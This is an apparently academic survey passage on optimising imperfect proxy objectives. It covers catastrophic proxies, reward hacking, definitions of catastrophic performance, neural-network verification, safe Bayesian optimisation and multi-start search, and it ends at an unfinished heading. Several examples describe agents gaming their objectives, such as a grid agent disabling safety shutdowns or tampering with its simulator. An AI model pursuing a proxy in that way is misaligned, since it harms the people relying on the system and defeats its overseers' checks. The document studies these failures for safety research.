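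Cross and colleagues illustrate this with two trains approaching a junction with two switches. The four possible settings have true values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for a crash, 0. An objective that matches the first three but gives the crash a 1 satisfies any condition that allows one disagreement in four. With 30 switches, the condition would have to rule out even one wrong score among 2^30 settings, just over a billion.

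The theorem concerns the limit of unbounded optimisation, but much less can be enough. One of the optimisers that Cross and colleagues consider multiplies the probability of each option by e^(kL) and rescales the results to add up to 1, where k is the optimising power. Applied to the billion plans, starting from uniform sampling, it gives these results:

| Optimising power k | Chance of a catastrophic plan | Average true value |
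|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.6% | 0.87 |
| 100 | 64% | 0.32 |
| 150 | 99.7% | 0.002 |

A catastrophic proxy needs more wrong scores if people regard some states as perfect. It must lower the score of every perfect state as well as raise the score of the worst one, since otherwise some optimiser could choose a perfect state. With n perfect states and a U that takes at least three different values, such a proxy exists only if β is at least (n + 1)/|X|. If 1% of the billion plans were perfect, the proxy would need more than ten million wrong scores, so a limit of β = 10^-6 would exclude it.

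The theorem does not rule out catastrophic plans. Suppose L gives a score of 1 to the ten million perfect plans and also to the 1,000 catastrophic ones. L is not a catastrophic proxy in the strict sense, but an optimiser that breaks ties at random will return a catastrophic plan about once in 10,000 runs, or 100 times as often as an unselected draw. The theorem also relies on a maximum score of 1. Reward models usually have no maximum, so a single scoring error can rank a catastrophic plan above all the perfect ones.

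In a continuous domain, no level of agreement short of perfect guarantees that a learned objective L is safe to maximise. Cross and colleagues let L and the true objective U be continuous functions from the unit cube to [0, 1]. They require that L differ from U by more than a tolerance α with probability below β, under whatever sampling distribution the testers use, provided it has a density. However small α and β are, for every U there is an L that meets this requirement and is still catastrophic at its maximum.

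The construction resembles the bump argument, but with the bump at the worst option. We first multiply U by 1 − α/2, which changes each value by at most α/2 and brings every peak below 1. We then add a spike that reaches 1, with a dip beside it so that the lowest score stays at 0, in a ball around the worst option small enough to satisfy β.

Cross and colleagues concede that such a proxy is not particularly natural, and they expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned when the agreement condition is strong. But a proxy with a broad, gentle hill in place of a narrow spike can pass the same test. With 100 dimensions, uniform sampling and β = 10^-6, the ball can have a radius of 2.1. An engineer starting from its centre could move any four of the 100 settings from one extreme to the other and still be inside it.

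L can also fail when it includes everything that people care about but gives some of it the wrong weight. In another of the paper's examples, a restaurant agent values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, as its owners do. Cross and colleagues prove that some objective of this kind will drive the true value down to a given level if and only if some efficient compromise has a true value at or below that level. A compromise is efficient if neither attribute can improve without a loss in the other. In the restaurant, one efficient compromise is to serve as many meals as possible and satisfy no customers.

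How much the owners lose this way depends on which compromises between the attributes are possible. Suppose the two attributes can take any non-negative values x and y with x² + y² ≤ 1, the owners value 2x + y, and the agent values x + 2y. The agent's choice gives the owners 80% of the best value available. Even an agent that gives x almost no weight gets them about 45%, well above the worst state, in which both attributes are zero. The true value can fall to its minimum only if the set of possible states has a shape that Cross and colleagues themselves consider unnatural.

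### Loss and catastrophe

Optimising one imperfect proxy may lose a fifth of the available value, while optimising another wrecks the railway. These outcomes call for very different precautions, but an earlier definition, from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), does not distinguish between them. It counts a pair of reward functions as hackable if the two functions rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite orders. For example, suppose that cleaning the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen are equally valuable, but a robot's reward counts only the attic. The robot gets more reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both other rooms, even though cleaning both is more valuable, so the pair is hackable.

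If the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, the reward and the true value form an unhackable pair as long as the robot must either clean a room or leave it. The pair becomes hackable once the robot can choose at random, because cleaning the attic on a coin toss has an average reward of 0.5 and an average true value of 0.5, while always cleaning the kitchen has a reward of 0 and a true value of 1.

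Two rewards are unhackable if no change of policy raises one while lowering the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all policies, including randomised ones, this holds only if the rewards rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If a policy takes every action some of the time, a small adjustment can shift these frequencies in any direction the environment allows. Unless the two sums always rise and fall together, or one never changes, some adjustment raises one and lowers the other.

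Almost every learned objective is therefore hackable, including many that do no harm. For example, a robot that cleans only the attic still does something useful. The definition of hackability leaves out how much is lost, whether the result is worse than having no robot, and whether an optimiser would ever choose the policy that causes the loss. Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as conservative and call for work on when a hackable proxy is safe with high probability or under limited optimisation.

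Regret has a similar weakness, because it can be large even when an agent does no harm. Suppose the best possible agent would achieve a value of 100 and having no agent would give a value of 10. An agent that achieves 40 has a regret of 60, but it has made people much better off. The boat that circles in the lagoon also has a huge regret, though it has hurt nobody.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, therefore measure an agent against two other values. The baseline value B is what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value O is what a course of events unrelated to human preferences would be worth. Formally, it is the expected value of a random sequence of world states that is independent of those preferences and has the shortest possible description as a computer program. An agent's expected value V is η-catastrophic, for η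 between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ B − η(B − O)

If B = 10 and O = 0, an agent that achieves 9 has knocked over a vase, while one that achieves 1 has destroyed 90% of what people had built.

The paper's main example is a city in the computer game Minecraft, whose world consists of cells filled with materials such as wood or air. An agent that pressed random keys would leave the city almost untouched. Filling every cell at random would leave no city, and the resulting state would have roughly the orthogonal value. A malicious agent might do even worse by building the city that its designer most detests. Cross and colleagues use "full catastrophe" to mean the worst possible state. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy consider this the wrong standard for an agent that does harm only as a by-product of pursuing something else.

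The argument that simple, unrelated states are always this bad is informal. It rests on the judgement that no very short program could describe a city worth having, and the three researchers admit that someone could contrive a programming language in which one does. Still, the definition improves on the one in their paper *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, which based the lower reference point on an agent competently pursuing an unrelated goal. They abandoned that version because it relied on facts about the agent's behaviour that are not obvious.

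Because V is an average, the new definition can class an agent as beneficial even if it causes a catastrophe in rare cases. An agent that scores 20 in 999 of 1,000 runs, and scores 0 in the other because it destroys everything, averages 19.98. It counts as beneficial, although few engineers would agree to run it.

### The information in a safe objective

The theorems of Cross and colleagues each give an example of one bad objective among many. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* makes stronger assumptions and reaches a stronger conclusion, which applies to every objective that contains too little information about U.

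Marklund and colleagues explain the result with a simple case. Each outcome is safe with probability s and attainable with probability a, independently of everything else. The designers fix L before anyone knows which outcomes are attainable. The agent then finds out and brings about the attainable outcome with the highest score. If this outcome is to be safe with probability v, where v is greater than s, L must contain at least

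(1/a) × [v log(v/s) + (1 − v) log((1 − v)/(1 − s))]

bits of information about U, with logarithms to base 2. The square bracket is a standard measure of how much information it takes to turn a chance of s into a chance of v.

To see where 1/a comes from, suppose we sort the outcomes at random into 1/a groups, and the agent's situation makes only one group attainable. The designers don't know which group that will be, so they must ensure that the outcome L scores highest in a typical group is safe. Because the groups are independent, information in L about one doesn't help with another, and the amount L needs adds up across groups.

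Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, the designers want a 90% chance of safety, and each outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable. The bracketed term is then 8.5 bits and the total is 8.5 billion bits. A person who compares two answers supplies at most one bit, so designers with no other source of information would need at least 8.5 billion comparisons. That much information fits in about a gigabyte, far less than a reward model with ten billion parameters can store, so the shortage is in what people can supply. The number of comparisons overstates this shortage, because most reward models start from a language model that has already learned a good deal about human preferences from text.

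Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one safe outcome for the electricity-grid agent, including all its future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes. They also suggest that the contingency plan might list millions or billions of such outcomes.

These numbers are so large because of the independence assumption. If designers can infer nothing about the safety of one outcome from the safety of another, they cannot teach a general rule such as "do not tamper with the simulator". Marklund and colleagues recognise this and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known categories and every outcome in a category has the same true value. This version replaces *a* in the bound with the chance that the agent can reach a given category.

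They argue that this hardly helps, but they assume that similar outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable, which makes a category no easier to reach than a single outcome in it. That seems too pessimistic for broad categories. If a competent agent can nearly always find some way to keep the grid running without touching the safety thresholds, a is close to 1 and the bound in the numerical example falls from 8.5 billion bits to 8.5 bits. Designers might still need more information than that, but the theorem would no longer prove it. How much information a safe objective needs therefore depends on whether safe outcomes form a few large, recognisable categories or very many unrelated ones.

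The theorem also assumes that L never changes once the agent starts to learn about the world. Marklund and colleagues think designers could plausibly do better by correcting L as they watch the agent, or by letting the agent ask questions. They also leave open what happens with systems whose training stopped early and whose parameters no longer change, as with many systems in use.

### From existence to likelihood

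Cross and colleagues acknowledge that their results prove only that catastrophic proxies exist. To calculate how often training produces one, they would need a probability distribution over the objectives that training might yield. They suggest one that favours simple functions, as trained networks seem to do, but note that the choice of programming language used to measure simplicity can make the answer as high or low as one likes.

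The example of the billion plans shows what such a distribution would have to specify. Suppose L is right about every plan except 1,000 chosen at random, and that it gives each of these a random score between 0 and 1. About 100 of them will score above 0.9, higher than any correctly scored plan, so the winner is almost certain to be a plan that L has misjudged. Because the misjudged plans were chosen at random, the winner has only a one-in-a-million chance of being catastrophic. Its average true value is about 0.5, so the optimiser does no better on average than picking a plan at random.

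Now suppose that 500 of the 1,000 errors fall on catastrophic plans. The share of wrong scores is still 10^-6, but the highest-scoring plan is catastrophic half the time. This risk depends on the share of overrated plans that are catastrophic, and neither β nor the average error measures that share.

The share is likely to be high in some settings and low in others. The grid agent raises its score by disabling the shutdowns that prevent a blackout, so the same action causes both the error and the danger. Everitt and colleagues make a related point about the shower and the lagoon, where the agent prefers exactly the states that are corrupt, which would be very unlikely if corruption were random. By contrast, optimising the score of a reward model that overrates long or flattering answers will produce many such answers, but few are likely to be catastrophic.

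## The case that known structure restores guarantees

The bump argument fails when engineers know a limit on how steeply a function can rise, because a finite number of queries can then bound its values across the whole domain. Similar proofs are possible when engineers know the formula that computes a score, as they do for any neural network whose weights they have.

### A limit on steepness

A function L has Lipschitz constant K if moving a distance r through the domain never changes the score by more than K × r:

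|L(x) − L(y)| ≤ K‖x − y‖ for all options x and y

Kvasov and Sergeyev (2013), in *Lipschitz gradients for global optimization in a one-point-based partitioning scheme*, describe a bound on slopes as one of the natural and powerful assumptions in global optimisation. Let K be that bound and M the best score a search has found, and suppose some untried option z scores M + h, where h > 0. An option at distance r from z scores at least M + h − Kr, so every option less than h/K from z beats M. If the search has placed a query in every ball of radius h/K, it has already found one of these options. This contradicts M being the best score found, so no such z exists.

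Suppose the options fill a cube with sides of length 1 in d dimensions, and the distance between two options is the largest difference in any single setting (the maximum norm). If the score changes by at most K = 10 per unit of distance, it changes by at most h = 0.5 within a radius of 0.05. We cut each side into ten equal lengths and query the centre of every small cube. Every option lies within 0.05 of a centre, so no score exceeds the best one found by more than 0.5. This takes 10^d queries, which is 100 in two dimensions and 10^20 in twenty. At a million queries a second, the twenty-dimensional search would take about three million years.

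The same reasoning applies to hazards if K limits the steepness of the true value U. If a measurement shows that an option's true value u is above the catastrophic level c, every option within a distance of (u − c)/K is also safe. If all the centres have true values of at least c + 0.5, the cube contains no hazard. The searcher needed endless queries in the density theorem only because it had no value for K.

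The guarantee holds as long as K is not underestimated, but overestimating K increases the number of queries. Doubling K doubles the number needed along each side, which multiplies the total by about a million in twenty dimensions.

Kvasov and Sergeyev also study a stronger assumption, a limit K on how fast the gradient changes. At the top of a peak inside the domain the gradient is zero, so the score falls by at most Kr²/2 within a distance r, and a peak of height h fills a ball of radius at least √(2h/K). Searching for peaks half as high then multiplies the number of queries by 2^(d/2) instead of 2^d. In twenty dimensions, that is about 1,000 instead of a million. The number of queries still grows exponentially with dimension.

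### Branch and bound

A uniform grid queries unpromising areas as densely as promising ones. Branch and bound avoids this by discarding whole areas at once. *A Decomposition-Based Data-Driven Branch-and-Bound Approach for Black-Box Global Optimization* (Fasiku and Tang, 2026) describes the method for minimisation, and it works the same way for maximisation. The method splits the domain into parts and computes an upper bound on the score in each part. It discards any part whose bound is no higher than the best score found so far, because that part cannot contain anything better. It then splits the part with the highest remaining bound and repeats, stopping when no bound exceeds the best score by more than a chosen tolerance.

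For example, let the options be the numbers from 0 to 1, let K = 2, and let the method query the midpoint of each part. The upper bound for each part is its midpoint's score plus K times half its length.

| Part | Score at midpoint | Upper bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.60 | 1.60 | split |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.90 | 1.40 | split |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 | discard |
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.90 | discard |
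| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.85 | 1.10 | keep |

Five queries prove that the highest score lies between 0.90 and 1.10 and that no option outside the range from 0.25 to 0.5 scores above 0.90. The list of parts and bounds is a certificate, because the parts cover the domain and each bound holds for every option in its part. Without K, five random samples with the same scores would establish nothing about the options between them. To certify that there are no hazards, engineers would compute lower bounds on U and discard each part whose bound is at least c. If no parts remain, H is empty.

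The guarantee holds only if the bounds are valid. When the formula for the objective is known, software can derive the bounds by working through it one operation at a time. When the objective is a black box, the bounds have to come from samples. Fasiku and Tang describe one way to do this, fitting a simple curve that stays on the correct side of every sampled score, but they note that the curve may not be a valid bound elsewhere. A later version adds a Lipschitz condition, but its guarantee depends on dense sampling and an accurate estimate of the Lipschitz constant K, both of which are difficult in high dimensions.

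The number of parts can also grow exponentially with dimension, unless the problem has further structure. Fasiku and Tang exploit such structure in objectives that are sums of components sharing only a few variables. Suppose an objective has twenty settings and six components, and each component depends on three settings of its own plus two that all six share. If the engineers can query the components separately, and the components' Lipschitz constants add up to 10, each component needs a grid of only 10^5 points, for a total of 600,000 queries instead of 10^20.

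### Reading the weights

Engineers who have a reward model's weights can calculate a value for K instead of assuming one. The simplest method multiplies together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a distance. If ten layers each stretch distances by a factor of up to 3, K is at most 3^10, or 59,049. Limits calculated this way are valid but usually much too high to be useful. Neural-network verifiers get tighter limits by calculating them for one region of inputs at a time.

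Consider a network of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. The network takes a number x between −1 and 1 and returns A − B, where A = ReLU(x + 1) and B = ReLU(x). The crudest method tracks a range for each unit. A lies between 0 and 2 and B between 0 and 1, so A − B must lie between −1 and 2. The true range is 0 to 1. The estimate is loose because it ignores that A and B depend on the same x.

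Linear bound propagation keeps track of that dependence. Here A always equals x + 1, and B is at least a × x for any slope a between 0 and 1, so the result is at most 1 + (1 − a)x. With a = 0 the upper bound is 2, and with a = 1 it is exactly 1. Modern verifiers search for the best slopes. If the bounds are still too loose to prove the property, the verifier splits the problem, either by dividing the input region or by treating a unit's "on" and "off" states as separate cases. This is branch and bound again, and with 300 units there could be up to 2^300 combinations of states.

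Probably no method avoids this explosion in every case. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, even for simple properties over a bounded domain (recounted in Agarwal, 2026, *No Certificate for Alignment*). An input that breaks the property is easy to check once found, but unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method can always decide in a reasonable time whether such an input exists.

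Verifying ReLU networks can be hard because they can encode logic puzzles. In 3-SAT, which is NP-complete, the task is to set each variable to true or false so that every clause in a list holds, where a clause is a condition such as "a or b or not c". A network can take the variables as inputs between 0 and 1 and calculate whether every clause holds. A second output can detect inputs that are neither 0 nor 1, since x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero at 0 and 1 and positive between them. A verifier that could always quickly determine whether some input of only 0s and 1s makes every clause hold would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

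### What verifiers can handle

NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and many practical ones are easier. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on 13 verifiers. The test problems included 100 puzzles of the kind just described, with up to 100 variables each, and four verifiers solved them all. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. It either proved the property or found a counterexample in 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 problems.

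| Networks | Parameters | What each property covers | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | Small changes to one or more pixels of a given image | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changes of up to 1/255 in every pixel value of a given image | 123 of 200 |
| Sentence classifiers | about 4,000 | A box around the numerical codes of a sentence's paraphrases | 1,080 of 1,080 |
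| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight measurements | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | Every state in a bounded space of two to six dimensions | 12 of 12 |

The largest network had 138 million parameters, but its certificates covered only the neighbourhoods of particular images. The controller certificates covered a whole domain of at most six dimensions. A guarantee about the global optimum of a reward model would have to cover every possible answer, for a network far larger than any in the competition. The sentence classifiers come closest to that task, but a separate language model turned each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proofs applied only to the small network that classified those numbers. Even there, 662 of the 1,080 properties were false.

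A verifier's answers also need checking. ACT, another competitor, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer properties, including the 77 that the winner could not settle. But the designers of those tests had removed most cases with known counterexamples and warned that the rest might not expose false proofs. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other tests. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches near their extremes, and declares a property true if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound", and two of its 21 answers about image generators were wrong.

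Even α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer in a set of tests with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for verifiers to supply, with every positive result, a proof that a simpler program could check. They also caution that rounding can change a verdict when an output is very close to the limit.

Suppose, nevertheless, that a verifier could handle a full reward model. The engineers describe a region S that contains all of H and prove that L scores every option in S below some level τ. They also find one option outside S that scores at least τ. The global optimum of L must then lie outside S, and therefore outside H. This would give the engineers the guarantee they want only if they could write down a region S that contains every hazard.

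### Sound, complete and fast

Agarwal argues that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A sound verifier never certifies a misaligned system, a complete one never rejects an aligned system, and a tractable one runs in time polynomial in the size of the system. Any two of these properties can be achieved together. An exhaustive solver is sound and complete but can take exponential time. Bound propagation is sound and tractable but leaves some true properties unproved. A program that always answers "aligned" is complete and tractable but also certifies every misaligned system.

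One half of the argument is the NP-completeness result, which shows that no sound and complete verifier can always be fast unless P = NP. For architectures that can carry out any computation, Agarwal adds Rice's theorem, under which no program can decide every case, even with unlimited time. Agarwal acknowledges that the theorem does not apply to deployed language models, because their memory and numerical precision are finite.

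In the other half, Agarwal claims that a sound and fast verifier cannot be complete, even if P = NP, because it can examine only finitely many inputs. The example is a classifier that returns 1 when its input x exceeds a threshold θ and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Classifiers with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so a tester who never tries such an input cannot tell them apart. This limits black-box tests, but a verifier that reads the weights can look up θ. If P = NP, a white-box verifier for ReLU networks over a bounded domain could be sound, complete and fast, so the second barrier is not independent of the first in the way Agarwal claims. The trilemma still holds for white-box verifiers, but only because of NP-completeness.

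Agarwal's experiment has a similar weakness. It trained a network with two inputs and 32 ReLU units to output at least 0.5 throughout a square. A simple range-tracking verifier proved this for 49% of the square but failed at 64% and above. The network's measured accuracy was 95%, so the property may be false in part of the square, and if so the verifier was right not to certify it. In any case, an exhaustive verifier could check the whole square, because 32 units divide a plane into at most 529 pieces and the network is linear on each.

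*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that verification has a limit that no amount of computing power can remove. A fixed set of axioms can describe only a limited amount of information, so some true statements about cases containing more information than that cannot be proved from them.

All of these results concern verifiers that must give the right answer about every system. Engineers need a proof about only one system, and they can choose one that is easy to verify, though it will perform less well. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers trained to make proofs easier. One of them labelled 83.5% of its test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% would still be labelled correctly after small changes. Ordinary networks exceed 95% accuracy on the same images.

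### Avoiding harm during the search

Verification happens before anyone acts on an option, but the true values of some options can only be learned by trying them. Safe Bayesian optimisation is designed for such cases. Its best-known method, SafeOpt (Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause, 2015), starts from at least one option already known to be safe and tests only options that it can show to be safe from its measurements so far.

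Suppose a chemist heats a reaction in a sealed vessel. At 50°C the pressure is 8 bar below the bursting point, and the chemist assumes that this margin changes by at most 2 bar per degree. If so, every temperature from 46 to 54°C is safe. The chemist tries 53°C, measures a margin of 6 bar, and can now extend the safe range to 56°C. By repeating this step, the chemist can explore every temperature reachable through a chain of safe steps.

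SafeOpt uses noisy measurements to search for the best option while avoiding unsafe ones. It models the unknown function as a random surface, which gives a range of plausible values for every option, and uses the pessimistic end of that range to decide which options are safe. It then tests the most uncertain of the safe options that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set. With a probability the user sets in advance, it never tests an unsafe option and eventually finds a nearly optimal one among those it can safely reach. Later methods removed some of its restrictions. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause removed the need for a separate Lipschitz constant by relying on the random surface alone, and they tuned a small drone's controller this way. GoSafe can reach safe regions that are not connected to the starting point if a backup controller can take over when an experiment goes wrong.

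The guarantee requires the user to know in advance how rough the function can be, either through K or through a similar limit on the random surface. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues objected in 2024 that users rarely know this limit and in practice guess it, which voids the guarantee. For example, if the reaction runs away above 53°C and the margin then falls by 10 bar per degree, a test at 55°C bursts the vessel, even though the chemist's rule allows the test and gives a margin of at least 2 bar. The chemist could not have predicted this from the earlier measurements, in which the margin fell by only 2 bar over three degrees.

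Data can show that a proposed K is too low, but never that it is high enough. *SMGO-Δ* (Sabug, Ruiz and Fagiano, 2022) presents a related method that sets K to the steepest slope between any two measurements. The paper accurately describes the result as "unfalsified by the available data", but the bump argument shows that any larger K is also consistent with the same data. The method has a setting that controls how cautious the search is. It is meant for problems in which breaking a constraint during the search is tolerable, and it doesn't guarantee that every test will be safe.

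A trustworthy K has to come from knowledge of the subject, such as the physics of the reaction. That is realistic for many machines and chemical processes, but much less so for text. Changing one character can turn a dose of 10 milligrams into 90, so two answers that differ by a single token can have very different true values. Any valid K would therefore have to be so large that each safe measurement would provide almost no evidence about nearby answers.

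### From a specification to the world

A certificate proves that a system meets a specification. It gives no guarantee about U unless the specification excludes every hazard, and no verifier can check whether it does, because the designers have no formula for U. For example, engineers can prove that an image classifier gives the same label to every slightly altered version of a photograph, even if that label is wrong. They could likewise prove that the electricity-grid agent never loosens a safety threshold, but the agent could still tamper with the simulator.

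The same difficulty arises with the system's environment. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) explain that formal verification begins with models of the system and its environment, so its conclusions are only as good as those models. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) contrasts AI with traditional software, whose correctness depends on a fixed and known machine. For example, seL4, the core of an operating system, has been mathematically proved to meet its specification. But AI systems, especially robots, work in environments that their designers only partly know.

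*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes making these assumptions an explicit part of the guarantee. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a guarantee that the system meets the specification in that world model. The guarantee can be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that converges on such a limit as computing time increases.

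The proposal doesn't assume that people can write a perfect specification or describe the world exactly. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them, and suggest that harm may sometimes be easier to define for a particular setting than in general. They also want the world model to cover uncertainty that nobody can put a probability on. One way is to accept a plan only if it is safe in all of many possible world models. Where feasible, the model should predict too many possible effects rather than too few.

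One argument for the approach comes from civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence for the value of theory, though bridges are a favourable case because everyone agrees on what counts as a collapse and engineers can measure most of the forces involved.

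Critics of earlier proposals for provably safe AI had questioned whether such a world model is possible. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the argument that nobody can reliably link an agent's actions to their outcomes, because there is no complete analytic model of the physical world. It also cites Jilk's objection that "language of certainty" is unwarranted for the behaviour of agents. Dalrymple and colleagues can answer the second criticism because they allow probabilistic guarantees, but those probabilities are conditional on the model. Suppose a verifier proves that a plan has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm in each of 100 world models, and experts are 99% confident that at least one of the 100 is accurate. The proof then limits the overall risk to about 1%, almost all from the possibility that every model is wrong.

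Optimisation may make that more likely. A world model fitted to data will have errors, and an optimiser searching for profitable plans that the verifier will accept may settle on one whose dangers the model leaves out. The gap between L and U then reappears as a gap between the model and the world.

The first criticism is easier to answer for some systems than for others. A safety proof needs only a model that never underestimates the possible harm, which can be far simpler than a complete model. For example, an engineer can prove that a robot arm bolted to the floor with a reach of one metre cannot hit a person standing two metres away, whatever its controller does. An agent that writes software and corresponds with people has no such limit, because its effects depend on how people and other machines respond. A model broad enough to cover all those responses might leave the verifier unable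 to approve any plan, even a safe one.

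## Multi-start and restarts: what repetition fixes and what it makes worse

Engineers who cannot prove anything about L can still rerun their search from different starting points. A second run may end somewhere better, and a thousand runs will avoid most of the poor local optima where a single run would get stuck. This takes only computing time. But repetition does not correct a wrong objective, and it can make a catastrophe hundreds of times more likely.

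### Many starts, one winner

A local optimum's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a local search climbs to it. Multi-start repeats the climb from many random points. *A Stochastic Record-Value Approach to Global Simulation Optimization* (Rele, 2021) describes the method as two nested loops. The inner loop runs one local search until it meets a stopping condition. The outer loop selects each new starting point, usually independently of the earlier ones, and determines when the whole procedure ends.

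Let q be the share of starting points in the basin of the global optimum. One start misses the basin with probability 1 − q, so N independent starts all miss it with probability

(1 − q)^N

If q, the chance that a single start lands in the global optimum's basin, is 5%, then 45 starts give a 90% chance of finding the optimum, however many dimensions the domain has. Purely random sampling would need about nine billion draws for the same chance of hitting a ball of radius 0.1 in a ten-dimensional unit cube. Multi-start needs far fewer attempts because a start only has to land somewhere in the basin, and local search then moves from there to the optimum.

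Mendivil, Shonkwiler and Spruill, in *An analysis of Random Restart and Iterated Improvement for Global Optimization*, calculate that if each start has probability q of landing in the basin of the global optimum, the first success takes 1/q starts on average. When q is small, a user who makes that many starts still has about a 37% chance of missing the basin. In the same paper, they studied the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, using a local search that swaps two links of the route at a time. When the cities lie on the outline of a convex shape, every start leads to the shortest route, so q is 1. For cities scattered at random in a square, q generally fell as the number of cities grew.

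The method's weakness is that users rarely know q. Mendivil and colleagues note that users cannot learn it from a run, so they must estimate it from analysis or experience with similar problems.

### When to stop

If 100 starts have found the same ten optima again and again, it is natural to think that there are no others. Boender and Rinnooy Kan (1987), in *Bayesian Stopping Rules for Multistart Global Optimization Methods*, worked out how far the record supports this. They begin by treating every possible number of optima as equally likely and, for any given number, every division of the domain into basins as equally likely. Suppose n starts then find w different optima. Bayes' theorem gives three estimates:

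- expected number of optima: w(n − 1) / (n − w − 2)
- expected share of the domain in the basins already found: (n − w − 1)(n + w) / (n(n − 1))
- probability that no optimum remains unfound: the product of (n − 1 − i) / (n − 1 + i) for i from 1 to w

Suppose n = 100 starts have found w = 10 distinct optima. The expected total number of optima is then 990/88 = 11.25. The basins already found cover an expected 9,790/9,900 of the domain, or 98.9%, so the next start has a 1.1% chance of finding a new one. Yet the probability that the search has found every optimum is only about 33%, so at least one small basin probably remains.

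One stopping rule for multi-start ends the search when the expected number of optima rounds to the number already found. Once ten optima have been found, the rule requires 233 starts in total, which still leaves a 38% chance that at least one optimum is missing. Other rules balance the computation needed for further starts against the loss from stopping too early. On a standard test function with ten optima, only one of four such rules kept the search going long enough to find an optimum that the others missed, and it then continued for twice as long as necessary.

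Other stopping rules use different evidence. Betrò and Schoen (1987), in *Sequential stopping rules for the multistart algorithm in global optimisation*, use a statistical model of the scores of the optima found so far. *Stopping Rules for Box-Constrained Stochastic Global Optimization* offers three more rules, including one that tracks how much of the domain the search has covered. All these rules estimate how much of L remains unexplored, but they give no information about the true value of the optimum that the search will return.

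### The probability of what nobody has seen

The formulas of Boender and Rinnooy Kan use only the number of starts, n, and the number of distinct optima found, w, not how often each optimum appeared. Suppose one set of 100 starts finds each of ten optima ten times, while another finds one optimum 91 times and nine others once each. The estimated chance that the next start finds a new optimum is 1.1% in both cases, even though the nine optima found only once in the second set suggest that many other small basins remain unfound.

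The Good-Turing estimate takes this into account. It equals the share of starts whose optimum appears only once in the record, which is 0% for the first record and 9% for the second. An optimum that appears only once is one that the other 99 starts did not find, so this share estimates the chance that a further start will find something new, which statisticians call the missing mass. For the second record, 9% is much more believable than 1.1%, but the 0% for the first does not prove that nothing remains to be found.

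An estimate can be close in absolute terms and still be useless for rare catastrophes. Mossel and Ohannessian (2019), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, give a simple example. Suppose that 1,000 starts all end at the same optimum. In one possible world, all the other optima together attract one start in a million, and in another they attract one in 100 million. The record would look like this at least 99.9% of the time in either world, so any method of estimation must nearly always give the same answer in both. That answer is wrong by a factor of at least ten in one of them. (By the rule of three, a standard limit for clean records, the data would even be compatible with a rate of 0.3%.)

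If the unseen optima are hazardous and the engineers then make a million single runs, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63% in the first world and 1% in the second.

Mossel and Ohannessian prove that more data does not solve the problem in general. For every method of estimating the missing mass, there is a fixed distribution on which the relative error exceeds a certain level, with at least a certain probability, at arbitrarily large sample sizes. They construct it from pairs of outcomes, each pair half as likely as the one before. Within each pair, one outcome gets a quarter of the pair's probability and the other three quarters.

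Occasionally, a sample contains every outcome up to and including the first member of some pair, and none after it. If that pair has total probability s, all the rarer pairs together also have probability s. The missing mass is then 1.75s if the first member is the less likely of the two, and 1.25s if it is the more likely. The sample is the same either way, so no estimate can be within 10% of both values. For each pair, the proof uses the arrangement on which the method does badly.

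The theorem is numerically weak. It guarantees a relative error of at least one part in 10,000 with a probability of at least one in 10,000, though Mossel and Ohannessian did not try to find the best figures. It also requires infinitely many possible outcomes, whereas a search with finitely many optima would eventually find them all. The two-worlds example is the more practical warning because it applies to any number of starts that engineers can run.

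Assumptions about the distribution can restore accuracy. The Good-Turing estimate is reliable in relative terms when the probabilities fall off slowly, as in a power law, because new outcomes then keep appearing. Estimation is also possible when the probabilities are known to follow a simple formula, such as each being the same unknown fraction of the one before. But engineers would need a reason to believe that the probabilities of all the basins of L, including those they have never found, follow such a pattern.

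### Searches that take too long

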